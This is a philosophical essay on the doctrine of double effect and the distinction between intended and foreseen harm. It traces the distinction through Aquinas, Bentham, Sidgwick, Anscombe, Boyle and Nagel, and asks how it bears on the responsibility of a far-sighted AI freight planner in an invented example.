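# Intended and merely foreseen harm: does the distinction limit what a far-sighted agent answers for?

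## Intended harm, foreseen harm and agents that see far ahead

Under the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a grave harm, even a death, as a side effect of pursuing a good end, although it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine over several centuries, and secular writers now apply it to wartime bombing, pain relief for dying patients and the trolley problem. Its appeal comes largely from such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists six pairs of cases in which two agents cause a similar harm but many people judge them differently.

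The doctrine of double effect depends on the distinction between intended effects and foreseen side effects. An *intended effect* is one the agent aims at, either as its goal or as a means to its goal. A *foreseen side effect* is one the agent expects its action to cause but does not aim at. Humans can't predict very far ahead, so they seldom foresee many side effects. A *far-sighted agent*, one that correctly predicts a large share of the distant effects of its actions, would foresee a great many. An advanced AI system might be such an agent, and it is an open question whether double effect would limit its responsibility.

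### Aquinas on killing an attacker

Discussions of the distinction usually start from a passage in the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 64, article 7) by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. CCEL, an online library of Christian classics, has an English text titled *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* Augustine had written that he could not agree to killing a man to avoid being killed, unless the killer was a soldier or official acting for others. Aquinas sets against this a line in Exodus that clears a householder who kills a burglar.

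Aquinas starts from the observation that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. The intended effect determines the moral kind of the act, and any effect outside the intention is accidental. Someone who strikes an attacker in self-defence intends to stay alive, which is natural to every creature, so the blow is not unlawful merely because the attacker dies of it. It is unlawful if it is more violent than the defence requires. People need not forgo moderate self-defence to spare the attacker, since they owe more care to their own lives than to another's. But Aquinas allows only those with public authority, such as soldiers, to intend the killing, and even they sin if private hatred moves them.

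The person who dies in this passage is an aggressor, so the argument may not extend to killing innocent people. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas's wider account of innocent life forbids causing the foreseeable death of an innocent person, whether intended or not. If Weiss is right, the passage does little to justify bombing raids that kill bystanders.

It is unclear whether the passage contains the doctrine at all. Vicente Alonso concluded in a 1937 dissertation that Aquinas forbids killing the attacker only as an end in itself and allows it as a chosen means, which the later doctrine rules out. The Jesuit theologian Mangan disputed this reading in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949). His best reply comes from the passage itself, where Aquinas lets officials intend a killing as a means to the common good. So "intend" there has to cover means as well as final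 ends, and the ban on private persons intending the death should cover both too. That is a fair point, but Černý describes continuing disputes over the same Latin phrases.

### The four conditions

Whatever Aquinas meant, later theologians turned the idea into a checklist. Mangan gives the version that most writers now quote. A person may do something that will foreseeably have a good and a bad effect if four things are true together. In plain words:

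1. The action itself is good, or at least not wrong.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not what brings the good effect about.
4. The agent has a grave enough reason for putting up with the bad effect.

Mangan's example is Eleazar, a Jewish fighter in the First Book of Maccabees. Eleazar thinks the enemy king is riding the tallest elephant, so he fights his way to it and stabs it from below, foreseeing that it will crush him when it falls. On the story's terms, fighting the king's army is not wrong in itself. Eleazar wants to kill the king and does not want to die. His sword brings the elephant down, and his death contributes nothing to that. His grave reason for accepting death is the chance to kill a hostile king in battle.

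The second and third conditions distinguish intended from foreseen harm, since together they exclude the bad effect both as a goal and as a means. The fourth is the *proportionality test*, to which most writers add a duty to keep the side effects as small as possible. In the traditional Catholic version, the ban on intentionally killing the innocent is absolute. A secular version can be milder and hold only that a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing it as a means.

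The principle does not work like a formula. Mangan thought it perfectly valid but admitted that moralists who apply it to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions.

### Two bombers

The standard pair of cases isolates the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm. In *Morality and Consequences*, his Tanner Lectures of 1980, the philosopher Bennett describes one pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy country's morale and another who bombs a munitions factory. Writers call them the terror bomber and the tactical bomber. Each confidently expects his raid to kill ten thousand civilians, and the probabilities and the amount of good at stake are the same in both cases.

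Neither pilot wants the deaths for their own sake. The terror bomber kills civilians as a means of lowering morale. The tactical bomber aims to destroy the factory, and the civilian deaths are a side effect because nothing this pilot is trying to achieve depends on them.

Bennett wants something firmer than this picture, and finds it in Elizabeth Anscombe's view that what people intend depends on which of their beliefs explain what they do. This suggests asking each pilot whether they would have been less likely to fly if they had believed that no civilians would die. The terror bomber should answer yes and the tactical bomber no, but their answers depend on which other beliefs they change. If they change only that one belief, the terror bomber still expects morale to fall, and both fly. If they also change every belief connected with it by cause and effect, the tactical bomber, who thinks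 the factory cannot be destroyed without killing people nearby, must conclude that it will survive, and neither flies. The question separates them only if each pilot revises the belief about deaths together with beliefs about what the deaths would *lead to*. The terror bomber then no longer expects morale to fall, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory, because its destruction is not an effect of the deaths.

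Bennett points out that we can't tell the terror bomber from the tactical bomber by the cruder test of asking whether the pilot would be pleased to hear that many civilians had died. The tactical bomber would be pleased too, because few deaths would suggest that the bombs had missed.

The difference between the two pilots is real and can be stated fairly exactly. Bennett finds it so slender that he is not persuaded it matters morally. Most people who consider the example still feel that the terror bomber does something worse.

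### Permission, blame and answering for what happened

Calling the tactical bomber "responsible" for ten thousand deaths could mean several things, and much of the confusion about double effect comes from switching between those meanings.

One question is whether the pilot was permitted to fly the raid. This question is about the act and arises before anyone acts. The doctrine is only part of the answer, because a harm is never permissible just because it is a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor aims only to relieve pain, but the act is plainly indefensible.

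Whether the pilot deserves blame is a separate question. Bennett distinguishes the part of morality that guides people who are deciding what to do from the part that judges them for what they have done. He gives intentions a role only in the judging. That view is contested, but the distinction is useful even to someone who rejects his view of intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports an example from Warren Quinn that illustrates the difference. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter your home without permission, yet an *unjustified* break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. How hard an act is to justify does not determine how much blame it earns when it is unjustified.

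After causing harm, an agent owes the people affected an explanation, and perhaps an apology or repair, and can still owe these even if the act is found to have been right. A surgeon who was right to operate still owes the family an account of what happened if the patient dies. Aquinas says something close to this in a reply in his article on self-defence. A cleric who kills an attacker without intending to, and without sin, still becomes "irregular", a canon-law term for someone barred from taking or exercising holy orders. In the CCEL text, Aquinas adds that the same happens to a judge who justly condemns a man to death. The parallel with repair is loose, because irregularity is a loss of standing and compensates no one. But it is a consequence of having caused a death, even though the act was permitted and the agent is not to blame.

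The three questions could easily have different answers for an AI system. A person might think the system's plan was permissible, doubt that it makes sense to blame software, and still insist that someone explain the deaths to the relatives.

### Doing harm and allowing it

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is easy to confuse with the one between intending and foreseeing it, partly because of the traditional vocabulary. Mangan's fourth condition uses the word "permitting" for the evil effect, which suggests that the agent stands by while it happens. But the tactical bomber, who only foresees the civilian deaths, causes them just as surely as the terror bomber does.

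Whether an agent does or allows a harm depends on how their conduct is connected to it, while whether they intend or merely foresee it depends on what they were aiming at. All four combinations occur. The terror bomber does harm and intends it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who runs someone over because the only alternative was hitting a larger group, and who therefore does harm without intending it. In another of its examples, a person watches a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune, and so allows a harm and intends it. The most ordinary combination is allowing a harm that one foresees but does not intend. Bennett imagines knowing that a village in southern Africa will lose its water, that a tenth of his income would provide a well, and that no one else will pay. If he keeps the money, he allows a harm that he foresees and does not want.

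Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but Bennett argues that the difference has no moral weight of its own. Someone who holds either view can accept or reject double effect. It is therefore a mistake to defend a side effect as something the agent merely allowed if the agent in fact did the harm.

### A freight planner

In an invented example, an AI system that plans a city's freight can get medical supplies to hospitals sooner, which will save 10 lives. It has two plans.

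Plan A sends the lorries down a street where they will kill 2 people. The supplies would arrive just as quickly if the street were empty, so the plan makes no use of the deaths. Plan B stages a crash that kills 2 people and so clears the road for the lorries. The numbers match, as they do for the bombers, and in both plans the system does harm rather than allowing it. The difference is that Plan A's deaths are a side effect and Plan B's are part of the means. (Someone could object that Plan B needs only the crash and could do without the deaths. That is an instance of the *closeness problem*, the difficulty of saying when a harm is so tightly bound to the means that it must count as intended. For the sake of the example, the deaths count.)

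Suppose the system now has a much better forecast. Rerouting lorries changes who is on which road at which minute, and the effects of those changes spread. Over the following decades, under either plan, 1,000 people will die who would otherwise have lived, and 1,000 will live who would otherwise have died.

| | Deaths intended as a means | Deaths foreseen as side effects, old forecast | Deaths foreseen as side effects, better forecast |
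|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0 | 2 | 1,002 |
| Plan B | 2 | 0 | 1,000 |

A planner that could foresee all this is a limiting case. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about future events, but that experts still rate them below top human forecasters on questions of the form "if this happens, what follows?" All of the freight planner's questions are of this kind.

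A planner with better forecasts foresees more harms but intends the same ones as before, at least so long as the new predictions do not become its reasons for choosing. In the article after the one on self-defence, Aquinas holds that a person going about lawful business with due care is not guilty if someone dies by chance. That excuse covers almost all the distant effects of human action, but better forecasts take it away from the planner because a death it has predicted is hard to attribute to chance.

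If an agent answers for everything it foresees, as Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick held in different ways, the planner now answers for 1,002 deaths under Plan A instead of 2, although the lorries do the same things as before. Double effect's ban on intended harm still applies only to the 2 deaths in Plan B, but its fourth condition requires a grave enough reason for the side effects, which now include the other 1,000 deaths.

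The net gain is 8 lives under either forecast, but the later rescues cancel the later deaths only if a death prevented counts as much as a death caused. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that it does not, because doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm. If that is right, the 1,000 rescues do not cancel the 1,000 deaths, and a plan that was easy to justify on a short forecast may be hard to justify on a long one.

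## The view that an agent answers for everything it foresees

The freight planner answers for 1,002 deaths under Plan A only if it is irrelevant that the planner neither wanted nor needed them. People who hold that an agent answers for everything it foresees accept that agents have aims, and that a careful observer can tell an aim from a side effect. One of them drew that distinction more finely than most defenders of double effect have.

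### Bentham's stag hunt

Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), sorts the effects of an act by the part that the prospect of them played in the decision to act. An effect is *directly* intentional if the prospect of it helped cause the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if the person had it in mind and thought it likely, but the prospect of it did not help cause them to act. A directly intentional effect is *ultimately* intentional if the prospect of it would have been enough on its own to move the person, and *mediately* intentional if the prospect moved them only because the effect seemed to lead to something else.

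Bentham's example is William II of England, who died of a wound that Sir Walter Tyrrel gave him on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of the king, or saw no danger to him, the killing was unintentional. Suppose instead that he aimed at a stag, saw that he was just as likely to kill the king, and shot anyway. Then he killed the king intentionally, but obliquely. If he killed out of hatred, the death was ultimately intentional, and if he killed in order to rob the body, it was mediately intentional. The terror bomber is in the robber's position and the tactical bomber is in the position of the reckless hunter. (Bentham's oblique category takes in effects that are merely likely. Courts that kept the term narrowed it to effects foreseen as certain or nearly so.)

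Bentham distinguishes direct from oblique intention but gives the difference no moral weight of its own. He thinks that, strictly speaking, only pain and pleasure are good or bad in themselves, and other things are good or bad because they cause or prevent them. On his view, calling an intention good or bad is a loose way of talking about its consequences or the motive behind it. The robber's motive is worse than the hunter's, but the king dies in both cases.

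### Sidgwick's definition

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Sidgwick thinks it better, for exact discussion in morals and law, to count as intended all the consequences "foreseen as certain or probable". He admits that in ordinary speech a person's intention usually means the effects they desired.

Sidgwick's reason is that nobody accepts "I didn't want it to happen" as an excuse for a harm the speaker foresaw. Suppose a landlord turns off the heating in January to save money, and a tenant falls ill. He cannot excuse himself by pointing out that he would have been just as happy had she stayed well, or that her illness saved him nothing. He knew what the cold would do and chose that harm along with the savings. Sidgwick writes that such unwanted effects are "clearly chosen or willed by us".

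This view combines two claims, and only the second matters much. The first is Sidgwick's proposal to count all foreseen consequences as intended, which hardly anyone now accepts. The second is that an agent answers for a harm it foresees just as much as for one it aims at. This second claim can be true even if "intended" keeps its narrow meaning, so a defender of double effect cannot refute it by appealing to the definition of the word.

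Sidgwick also thinks that when people judge conduct wrong in the strict sense, they are judging the agent's choice of the effects it foresaw, not the effects that actually follow. On this view, an agent that foresees more effects chooses more of them and so answers for more, even if its physical movements stay the same.

In an earlier chapter, however, he leaves open whether people who act as a definite moral rule prescribes are responsible for all the foreseen results or only for those within a certain range. The answer makes little difference for a human being who can see a few weeks ahead, but nearly all the deaths in the freight planner's case might lie outside the range.

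### What the victims lose

The simplest argument for the view appeals to the harm done to the people who die. The two people whom the lorries hit under Plan A lose the rest of their lives, as do the two who die in the staged crash under Plan B. Their families grieve just as much when the deaths are a side effect. If the reason not to kill people is what death takes from them, that reason is equally strong against both plans.

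A defender of double effect will say that the agents differ in their stance towards the victim. Bennett tests this by imagining that each bomber's raid threatens only one civilian, you. The tactical bomber may be delighted if you survive the destruction of the factory, but the terror bomber has a reason to drop a second bomb if you survive. This makes the terror bomber feel more like an enemy.

Bennett replies that the feeling makes sense only if the terror bomber is more likely to kill you, whereas the distinction is supposed to matter even when your death is certain in both cases. He adds that the tactical bomber also works hard at a course of action that leads to your death. The tactical bomber may overcome political resistance to the raid, evade the air defences and repair a faulty bombsight, and his efforts differ from the terror bomber's only at the very end.

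This reply is weaker for far-sighted agents than for humans. Human plans often fail, so a person who needs someone dead is more dangerous to the victim than one who merely expects the death. A far-sighted agent's plans seldom fail. The better its forecasts, the closer it comes to the certainty that Bennett stipulates, and the less difference it makes to the victim's safety whether the agent needs the death or merely expects it.

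### No rationale that survives

Bennett finds problems with several other explanations of why aiming at a harm should be worse. One is that the terror bomber kills "directly", but it is hard to see what could be more direct than dropping live bombs onto people's heads, as the tactical bomber does. Another is that the tactical bomber kills reluctantly and would spare the civilians if he could, but the terror bomber would also spare them if he knew how to break morale without killing anyone.

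Bennett also finds the structure of the position odd. Intending one thing is usually worse than intending another because the thing itself is worse. Here the deaths are equally bad, so the extra badness has to come from the intention alone. He calls this an oddity and not an absurdity, which seems right.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan makes the broader attack. In *Précis of The limits of morality* (1991), he writes that one target of his book is the belief that some acts are forbidden even when they would promote the overall good. A ban on intended harm is a belief of this kind. Kagan grants that the ban has some appeal, because an agent who intends harm seems to use the victim or to aim at evil. He argues that neither idea can support the ban, and that the distinction between intended and foreseen harm sorts some cases in ways that people find unattractive.

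Reibetanz (1998) reports Kagan's point that an agent can treat people as a means by doing them good. A mining company that vaccinates its workers purely to keep the pits open uses their health for its own ends, and they are better off for it. So Plan B can't be wrong merely because it uses people. A defender can say that the wrong lies in using people harmfully. But Reibetanz observes that using someone just is treating them as a means, so calling it "use" cannot explain why harming them as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

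Enoch (2007), in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, proposes a different test, which is to imagine someone asking the question while still deciding what to do. An official who knows how many people each plan will kill and save now asks whether the deaths come before the benefit in the causal chain or off to one side of it. To Enoch that sounds like the wrong thing to ask, but others may not agree. "Are we killing these people to clear the road?" is the same question in plainer words, and it sounds like a good one. Enoch also doubts that the test works against a version of the distinction based on the agent's state of mind. He thinks the case against the distinction is stronger for governments than for individuals, so the stronger case would apply to the freight planner if a city runs it.

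These arguments proceed by elimination, showing that particular explanations fail, but a better one could still turn up. Enoch thinks the distinction appeals to people mostly because of their intuitions about cases, which have little independent argument behind them. Bennett concedes that he has no defence against someone who trusts those intuitions more than they trust his standard for what can matter morally.

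Sidgwick's argument can also be challenged where it moves from responsibility to permissibility. Even if the landlord answers for the tenant's illness as much as if he had aimed at it, it doesn't follow that the two acts need equally strong justifications. Oakley (1994) argues that a standard consequentialist argument against the moral relevance of the distinction between intended and foreseen harm fails.

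### The freight planner's account

The better forecast makes the planner responsible for 1,000 more deaths, but also for 1,000 more rescues. If causing a death counts no more than preventing one, the net gain is still 8 lives and the planner has the same reason to go ahead as before.

More foresight changes the verdict on a plan only when it changes whether the foreseen benefits outweigh the foreseen harms. Suppose the forecast had shown 1,000 later deaths but only 980 later rescues. The plan would then save 990 people and kill 1,002, so the planner should drop it. Few would call that an unreasonable burden, since it would be terrible to foresee such a result and ignore it.

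Most people who hold this view would also make the planner answer for the deaths that follow if it does nothing, because they deny that it matters in itself whether an agent does a harm or allows it. If the lorries stay on their old routes, the 10 patients die, and so do the 1,000 people whom the rerouting would have saved. The planner foresees those deaths as well, so its choice is between 1,002 deaths and 1,010.

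On this view, a far-sighted agent's responsibility is enormous, but it is limited by what the agent can do. Bennett considers someone who could save any one of a great many people but could not save them all. It is a consequence of this person's conduct that *all* of them died, but not that *most* of them died, because most would have died whatever the person did. Similarly, a planner with a fixed fleet of lorries answers for any shortfall from the best it could have done, but not for failing to save everyone whose death it foresaw.

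Plan B also comes to +8, so the view gives no reason to prefer Plan A. Many people will take this as evidence against the view.

### The right act and the person to blame

Calling an agent "responsible for 1,002 deaths" sounds like accusing it of mass murder. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, can avoid that implication by treating which act to choose and whether to blame the agent as separate questions.

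Sidgwick distinguishes the rightness of an act from the goodness of its motive. An act is *materially* right if the agent intends the right particular effects, in his wide sense of "intends". On one view that he describes, it is *formally* right only if a pure desire to do one's duty moves the agent. He borrows a case from Bentham in which a man prosecutes someone out of malice, believing him to be guilty. The prosecution may still be the man's duty, and it would be absurd to tell him not to prosecute because he can't get rid of his malice. In the opposite case, a man lies under oath to save a parent's life. Sidgwick thinks people can condemn what he chose to do while recognising that his motive was good.

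Blaming someone is also an act with effects, so a consequentialist can ask what good it would do. Blaming the planner's operators for 1,000 distant deaths that come with 1,000 distant rescues would probably do no good, since they could avoid the blame only by leaving the hospitals without supplies.

A consequentialist can even treat the two plans' designers differently. A system that stages crashes whenever it calculates that the benefits outweigh the harms will do great damage when it miscalculates, so people have good reason to condemn the disposition and redesign the system. On this account, Plan B's use of its victims is evidence that the agent may be dangerous, but it does not make that particular act any worse.

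### Anscombe's objection

Elizabeth Anscombe attacked the view in "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), the essay that gave consequentialism its name. She used the word more narrowly than most philosophers do now. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) explains her sense of it as the view that a person's responsibility for something does not depend on whether they intend it. Anscombe thought Sidgwick's definition of intention was plainly wrong, but she worried about the claim about responsibility, which she thought sounded edifying and led to corruption.

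In Anscombe's example, a man has a duty to support a child. It would be bad of him to stop because he no longer felt like paying, or to put pressure on someone else, even to do something admirable. Now suppose he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, and that going to prison would end his support for the child. On Sidgwick's view, he is just as responsible for the child's loss in this case as in the others, so he must weigh that loss against the disgraceful act. He may well decide that the act is less vicious than deliberately abandoning a child, and so be inclined to do it. Anscombe argues that once he thinks this way, only expected consequences will seem reasonable to consider, and he can go on to do something much worse than abandoning the child if he judges that no great harm will come of it.

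Her second charge is that if the man does the disgraceful thing and his calculation turns out wrong, he is apparently not responsible for the harm on Sidgwick's view, because he did not foresee it. An agent could then excuse itself from the results of the most disgraceful acts so long as it could "make out a case for not having foreseen them".

Anscombe proposes instead that people answer for the bad consequences of their bad actions, get no credit for the good consequences of those actions, and do not answer for the bad consequences of good actions. This would drastically limit the freight planner's responsibility if sending the lorries is a good action, since the planner would answer for none of the deaths that follow. If staging the crash is a bad action, the planner would answer for all the deaths that follow and get no credit for the 1,010 rescues. But this view requires someone to classify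 the action first, and it isn't clear that driving lorries down a street full of people is a good action until one has considered what happens to the people.

Cremaschi argues in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions* that Anscombe's picture of consequentialism reflects a poor understanding of how utilitarianism developed. She blames Sidgwick for the view that an agent answers for everything it foresees, but he was certainly not the first to hold it. Bentham had come close to it a century earlier, and the jurist John Austin made much the same claim in lectures in 1828. Her mistake about the view's origin does not make the view itself any more defensible.

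### How a consequentialist can answer

The case of the child is weaker than it looks, because Anscombe changes what the man is weighing. He starts by weighing the child's loss, but by the end he is comparing the disgraceful act with the viciousness of a father who walks away. Much of that viciousness lies in the father's motive, and Sidgwick keeps motives separate from the effects a person chooses. A man on his way to prison has no such motive. He has to weigh the disgraceful act against a child going without support, which is serious and which he would be wrong to ignore. He might also look for someone else to pay for the child's support.

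Her claim that he will end up considering nothing but consequences does not follow either. Someone could hold that people answer for every harm they foresee and also that some acts, such as betraying a friend, are wrong in themselves. Sidgwick's claim about responsibility fits consequentialism well but does not entail it.

How a consequentialist treats mistakes depends largely on whether actual or probable consequences matter, a question Broad (1914) raised. If actual consequences decide, the man's act was wrong however honest his forecast was, and his mistake affects only how much to blame him. If probable consequences decide, he can't clear himself just by reporting what he expected, because he must also have judged the evidence properly. A person who avoids looking has chosen to run a risk, and a consequentialist can hold them responsible for that choice.

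This answer matters more as foresight improves. An agent that can forecast decades ahead could otherwise limit the deaths it foresees, and so answers for, by choosing not to run the forecast. Its ignorance would excuse it only if the burden of forecasting would have outweighed the value of the information. An agent that does run the forecast can plead ignorance of very little, so the excuse Anscombe feared is least available to the agents whose mistakes might do the most damage.

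Her deepest complaint is that consequentialists think a good enough result could justify any act, and most of them accept that description. She thought the whole point of a strict prohibition was to stop fear or hope of consequences from tempting people. Suppose that Plan B, the staged crash, would save 11 patients and Plan A only 10. Plan B then comes out ahead, by 9 lives to 8. A consequentialist advising human officials could object that such killings breed fear and set precedents whose effects no human can predict. But the far-sighted planner has already predicted these effects and included them in the total.

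## The view that intended harm is harder to justify: double effect

Most people would refuse to stage the crash in Plan B even if it saved one more patient than Plan A, and defenders of double effect think they would be right. Bennett and Kagan have found fault with several of the obvious arguments for this view, but two others hold up better. Joseph Boyle, a Catholic philosopher, argues that an exceptionless ban on harm has to be a ban on *intended* harm, because nobody could obey any other kind. Thomas Nagel argues that people who aim at a harm let it guide what they do.

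### Boyle's argument

Boyle set out his argument in "Who Is Entitled to Double Effect?" (1991). With Germain Grisez and John Finnis, he had developed a modern form of natural law theory in which life, health, knowledge, friendship and a few other things are basic goods. Each is worth having for its own sake, and no amount of one is simply equivalent to an amount of another. Moschella's *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2023) restates the argument from within the same theory.

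1. Whatever a person chooses, some basic good suffers as a side effect. Moschella's example is turning down dinner with friends to work on a paper, which may leave the friends feeling snubbed. Staying idle is a choice too, and has side effects of its own.
2. An exceptionless rule against causing any such damage would therefore forbid every option a person has.
3. A rule that nobody could obey does not bind anyone.
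4. A person can always obey a rule against *intending* damage, if necessary by dropping the plan that requires it.
5. So if any bans on harm are exceptionless, they must be bans on intending it.

The fourth step also explains why bans on intending harm never conflict, because a person can refrain from intending a death, a maiming and a theft at the same time. Bans on causing harm do conflict, for example when a driver will hit someone whichever way he steers. Public Discourse (2011), an online journal, gives a medical example of the problem with a blanket rule against doing anything that harms innocent life. Under such a rule, patients could not refuse a treatment that might prolong their lives, however painful or expensive it was.

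Boyle makes the most direct case for treating the distinction between intended and foreseen harm as a limit on responsibility. The argument starts from the number of harms an agent foresees. If agents answered for every foreseen harm as strictly as for an intended one, they would be guilty whatever they did, and the rule would not help them choose. But they can keep a rule against intended harm however many harms they foresee. Most defences of double effect try to show that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it, but Boyle's argument doesn't depend on that.

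The limit applies only to the strict rule. Agents still answer for their side effects under looser standards, which they can seriously violate. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (2001), in *"Direct" and "Indirect"*, describe a hospital doctor who must give a patient her medication by midnight or she will die. He slips out to close a profitable deal instead. He doesn't intend her death, but they call it manslaughter, and think his sin may well be graver than that of a shopkeeper who kills a mobster for extorting money from her.

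### How far the argument reaches

The argument's first step is its weak point. A missed dinner does some damage to a friendship, but nobody proposes an exceptionless ban on damaging friendships. The ban people care about is on killing. Most people never foresee that they will cause a death, so they could apparently obey a rule against causing a death they foresee.

Large organisations would find it harder. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Bioethics in Brief* gives the example of selling a life-saving medicine to millions of people while foreseeing that a very few will die of rare allergic reactions. For a far-sighted agent, the first step of Boyle's argument is true of deaths generally. The freight planner foresees 1,000 later deaths under either plan, and most other changes to the traffic would presumably lead to a similar number. So the argument gets stronger as foresight improves, which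 is unusual among the arguments for double effect.

It still doesn't show that intention is the only workable limit. An absolute ban on *doing* harm would leave the planner one option, to keep the lorries on their old routes and allow 1,010 people to die. But that option exists only because the planner has a default to fall back on. Had the lorries already set out on the new routes, recalling them would kill people too. A far-sighted agent could do almost nothing under this ban, which makes it hardly better than a rule nobody can keep.

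Boyle's conclusion is also conditional. He shows what exceptionless bans would have to be like if there are any, so someone who thinks there are none can accept every step of his argument. *One Person's Modus Ponens* (1997), an essay on that argument, considers how this makes the Catholic position vulnerable. If exceptionless bans need the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, then discrediting the distinction also discredits the bans.

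### Nagel on letting evil steer

Nagel's argument doesn't assume that any ban is absolute. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he imagines a car accident that leaves the passengers badly hurt. The driver runs to the only house nearby, where an old woman is looking after her small grandchild, and begs to borrow her car. She is frightened and locks herself in the bathroom. He can't find the keys, and it occurs to him that she might tell him where they are if he twisted the child's arm outside the door.

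Twisting someone's arm is a much smaller evil than leaving several injured people without hospital care. Yet the driver still seems to face a serious dilemma, and Nagel asks why we resist twisting the arm.

His answer depends on what aiming at something involves. People who aim at a result keep track of it and adjust their actions when they start to miss. If the child doesn't cry out, the driver has to twist harder or try the other arm. The child's shout that it hurts is a reason to stop, but the driver takes it as a sign that the plan is working. Evil ought to repel people, so a person who pursues it, even as a means, is swimming "head-on against the normative current". Someone who merely foresees the pain makes no such adjustments and would carry on as before if it failed to occur.

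The two freight plans differ in this way. If the planner learns while preparing Plan B that the people in the crash will probably survive, it has to arrange a faster collision or choose a different car. If a passer-by is going to warn them, it has to keep the passer-by away. Under Plan A, if the planner learns that the street will be empty, it sends the lorries anyway.

A planner with excellent forecasts would seldom need to correct a plan once it was under way, because it would have made the corrections beforehand. To arrive at Plan B, it might have simulated 500 crashes and rejected 499 because the victims survived. So even if the victims are in equal danger under both plans, as in Bennett's reply about the bombers, the planner chose Plan B because it would kill them and did not choose Plan A for that reason.

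Nagel also points out an asymmetry. Many people think that aiming at evil as a means is worse than causing an equal evil as a side effect, but hardly anyone thinks that aiming at good as a means is better than causing an equal good as a side effect. If intention simply magnified the good or evil aimed at, it should do so in both cases. Nagel's account would lead one to expect the asymmetry, because it holds that only someone who aims at evil acts against the value of what they pursue.

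Even so, being guided by something bad can't be enough to make an act wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a dentist who probes a patient's teeth and asks where it hurts. The dentist is guided by pain just as Nagel's driver is, and moves the probe if there isn't any. Nobody objects, because the patient has agreed to it and stands to benefit. So Nagel's account needs a further condition about the victim, perhaps that the harm is imposed on someone for other people's sake. The crash victims meet that condition, but so do the pedestrians in Plan A, so it singles out Plan B only when combined with the agent's being guided by something bad.

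Nagel himself raises a deeper doubt. The driver could say that he is right to aim at the best outcome overall, which includes his friends' rescue and, as a small part, the child's pain. This looks perfectly rational from outside, as a choice between two states of the world, but from the driver's own position he is hurting a child on purpose. Nagel thinks that both standpoints are legitimate and that the dilemma has no natural resolution. His argument makes sense of the conviction that the driver would do something awful, but it can't show that this conviction should override the case for the rescue.

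The argument also applies less clearly to a machine. The freight planner compares forecasts of whole futures, which is the outside view that Nagel contrasts with the agent's own view. If the planner has no standpoint of its own, the resistance Nagel describes might belong instead to the officials who approve the plan.

Moschella also argues that rules about intention should be stricter because people fully control what they choose but not what happens next, which depends on outside causes and other people's choices. This reasoning is sensible for humans, but it loses force as foresight improves, because an agent that can predict those causes and choices can control the results much better.

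### Absolute and moderate versions

Philosophers call a moral rule against harming a *constraint* if an equal or slightly greater benefit to others cannot override it. Under the absolute version of double effect, Plan B would be wrong whether it saved 11 patients or 11 million. In *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, Cavanaugh (2014) holds that common morality includes some form of exceptionless ban on killing innocents.

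On the moderate version, harm used as a means is only "harder to justify", as Nye puts it in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*. Nagel also allows a strong enough reason to override a constraint, and Warren Quinn's revision of the doctrine is moderate too.

The difference is easier to see with a *harm weight*, the number of units of benefit needed to justify one unit of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a death foreseen as a side effect has a harm weight of 2 and a death intended as a means has a harm weight of 20. On the old forecast, Plan A causes 2 deaths as side effects, so it must save at least 4 people to be justified. It saves 10, so the planner may go ahead. Plan B uses 2 deaths as a means, so it must save at least 40, and 10 or 11 is far too few. If Plan B would save 50, the moderate version allows it but the absolute version still forbids it.

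Many people find the moderate version more believable, since they would not let a whole city die to avoid staging one crash. But Boyle's argument does not support it. If a large enough benefit can override a ban on causing harm, people can obey the ban even when it covers all the harm they foresee. This is why Boyle thought only absolutists were entitled to double effect.

Others disagree about which moral theories can include the doctrine. Nelson (1991), in *Conceptions of morality and the doctrine of double effect*, accepts that the case for the doctrine depends on a wider moral theory but does not think Boyle has shown that only his own theory has room for it. Woollard, in *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, goes further and argues that anyone who rejects consequentialism about right action needs double effect or a replacement for it. One of Woollard's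 reasons is that stating a nonconsequentialist theory requires distinguishing between respecting a value and promoting it. A rule against killing one person to prevent two killings, for example, requires respecting life in a way that does not promote it, and a theory that allows for such a rule has to specify what counts as disrespect. Intending a death is an obvious candidate, though not the only one.

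The moderate version restrains a far-sighted agent less than it restrains a human. A human official who thinks of staging a fatal crash will hardly ever have good reason to believe that it would save 40 people. A far-sighted planner could search a city for a driver whose death would, through a long chain of events, save hundreds. The further it sees, the more such drivers it is likely to find, and the moderate version could permit it to kill each of them. The absolute version would forbid these killings, even though the people they would have saved would die.

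### What the proportionality test asks

Under either version, side effects must still pass the proportionality test, which requires a reason grave enough for the harm or risk. Finnis and colleagues imagine a man who has been drinking at a party and drives home to save the cost of a cab. He has no adequate reason for endangering other people. If his hostess has a heart attack and he takes the same risk to drive her to hospital, he may well be acting reasonably.

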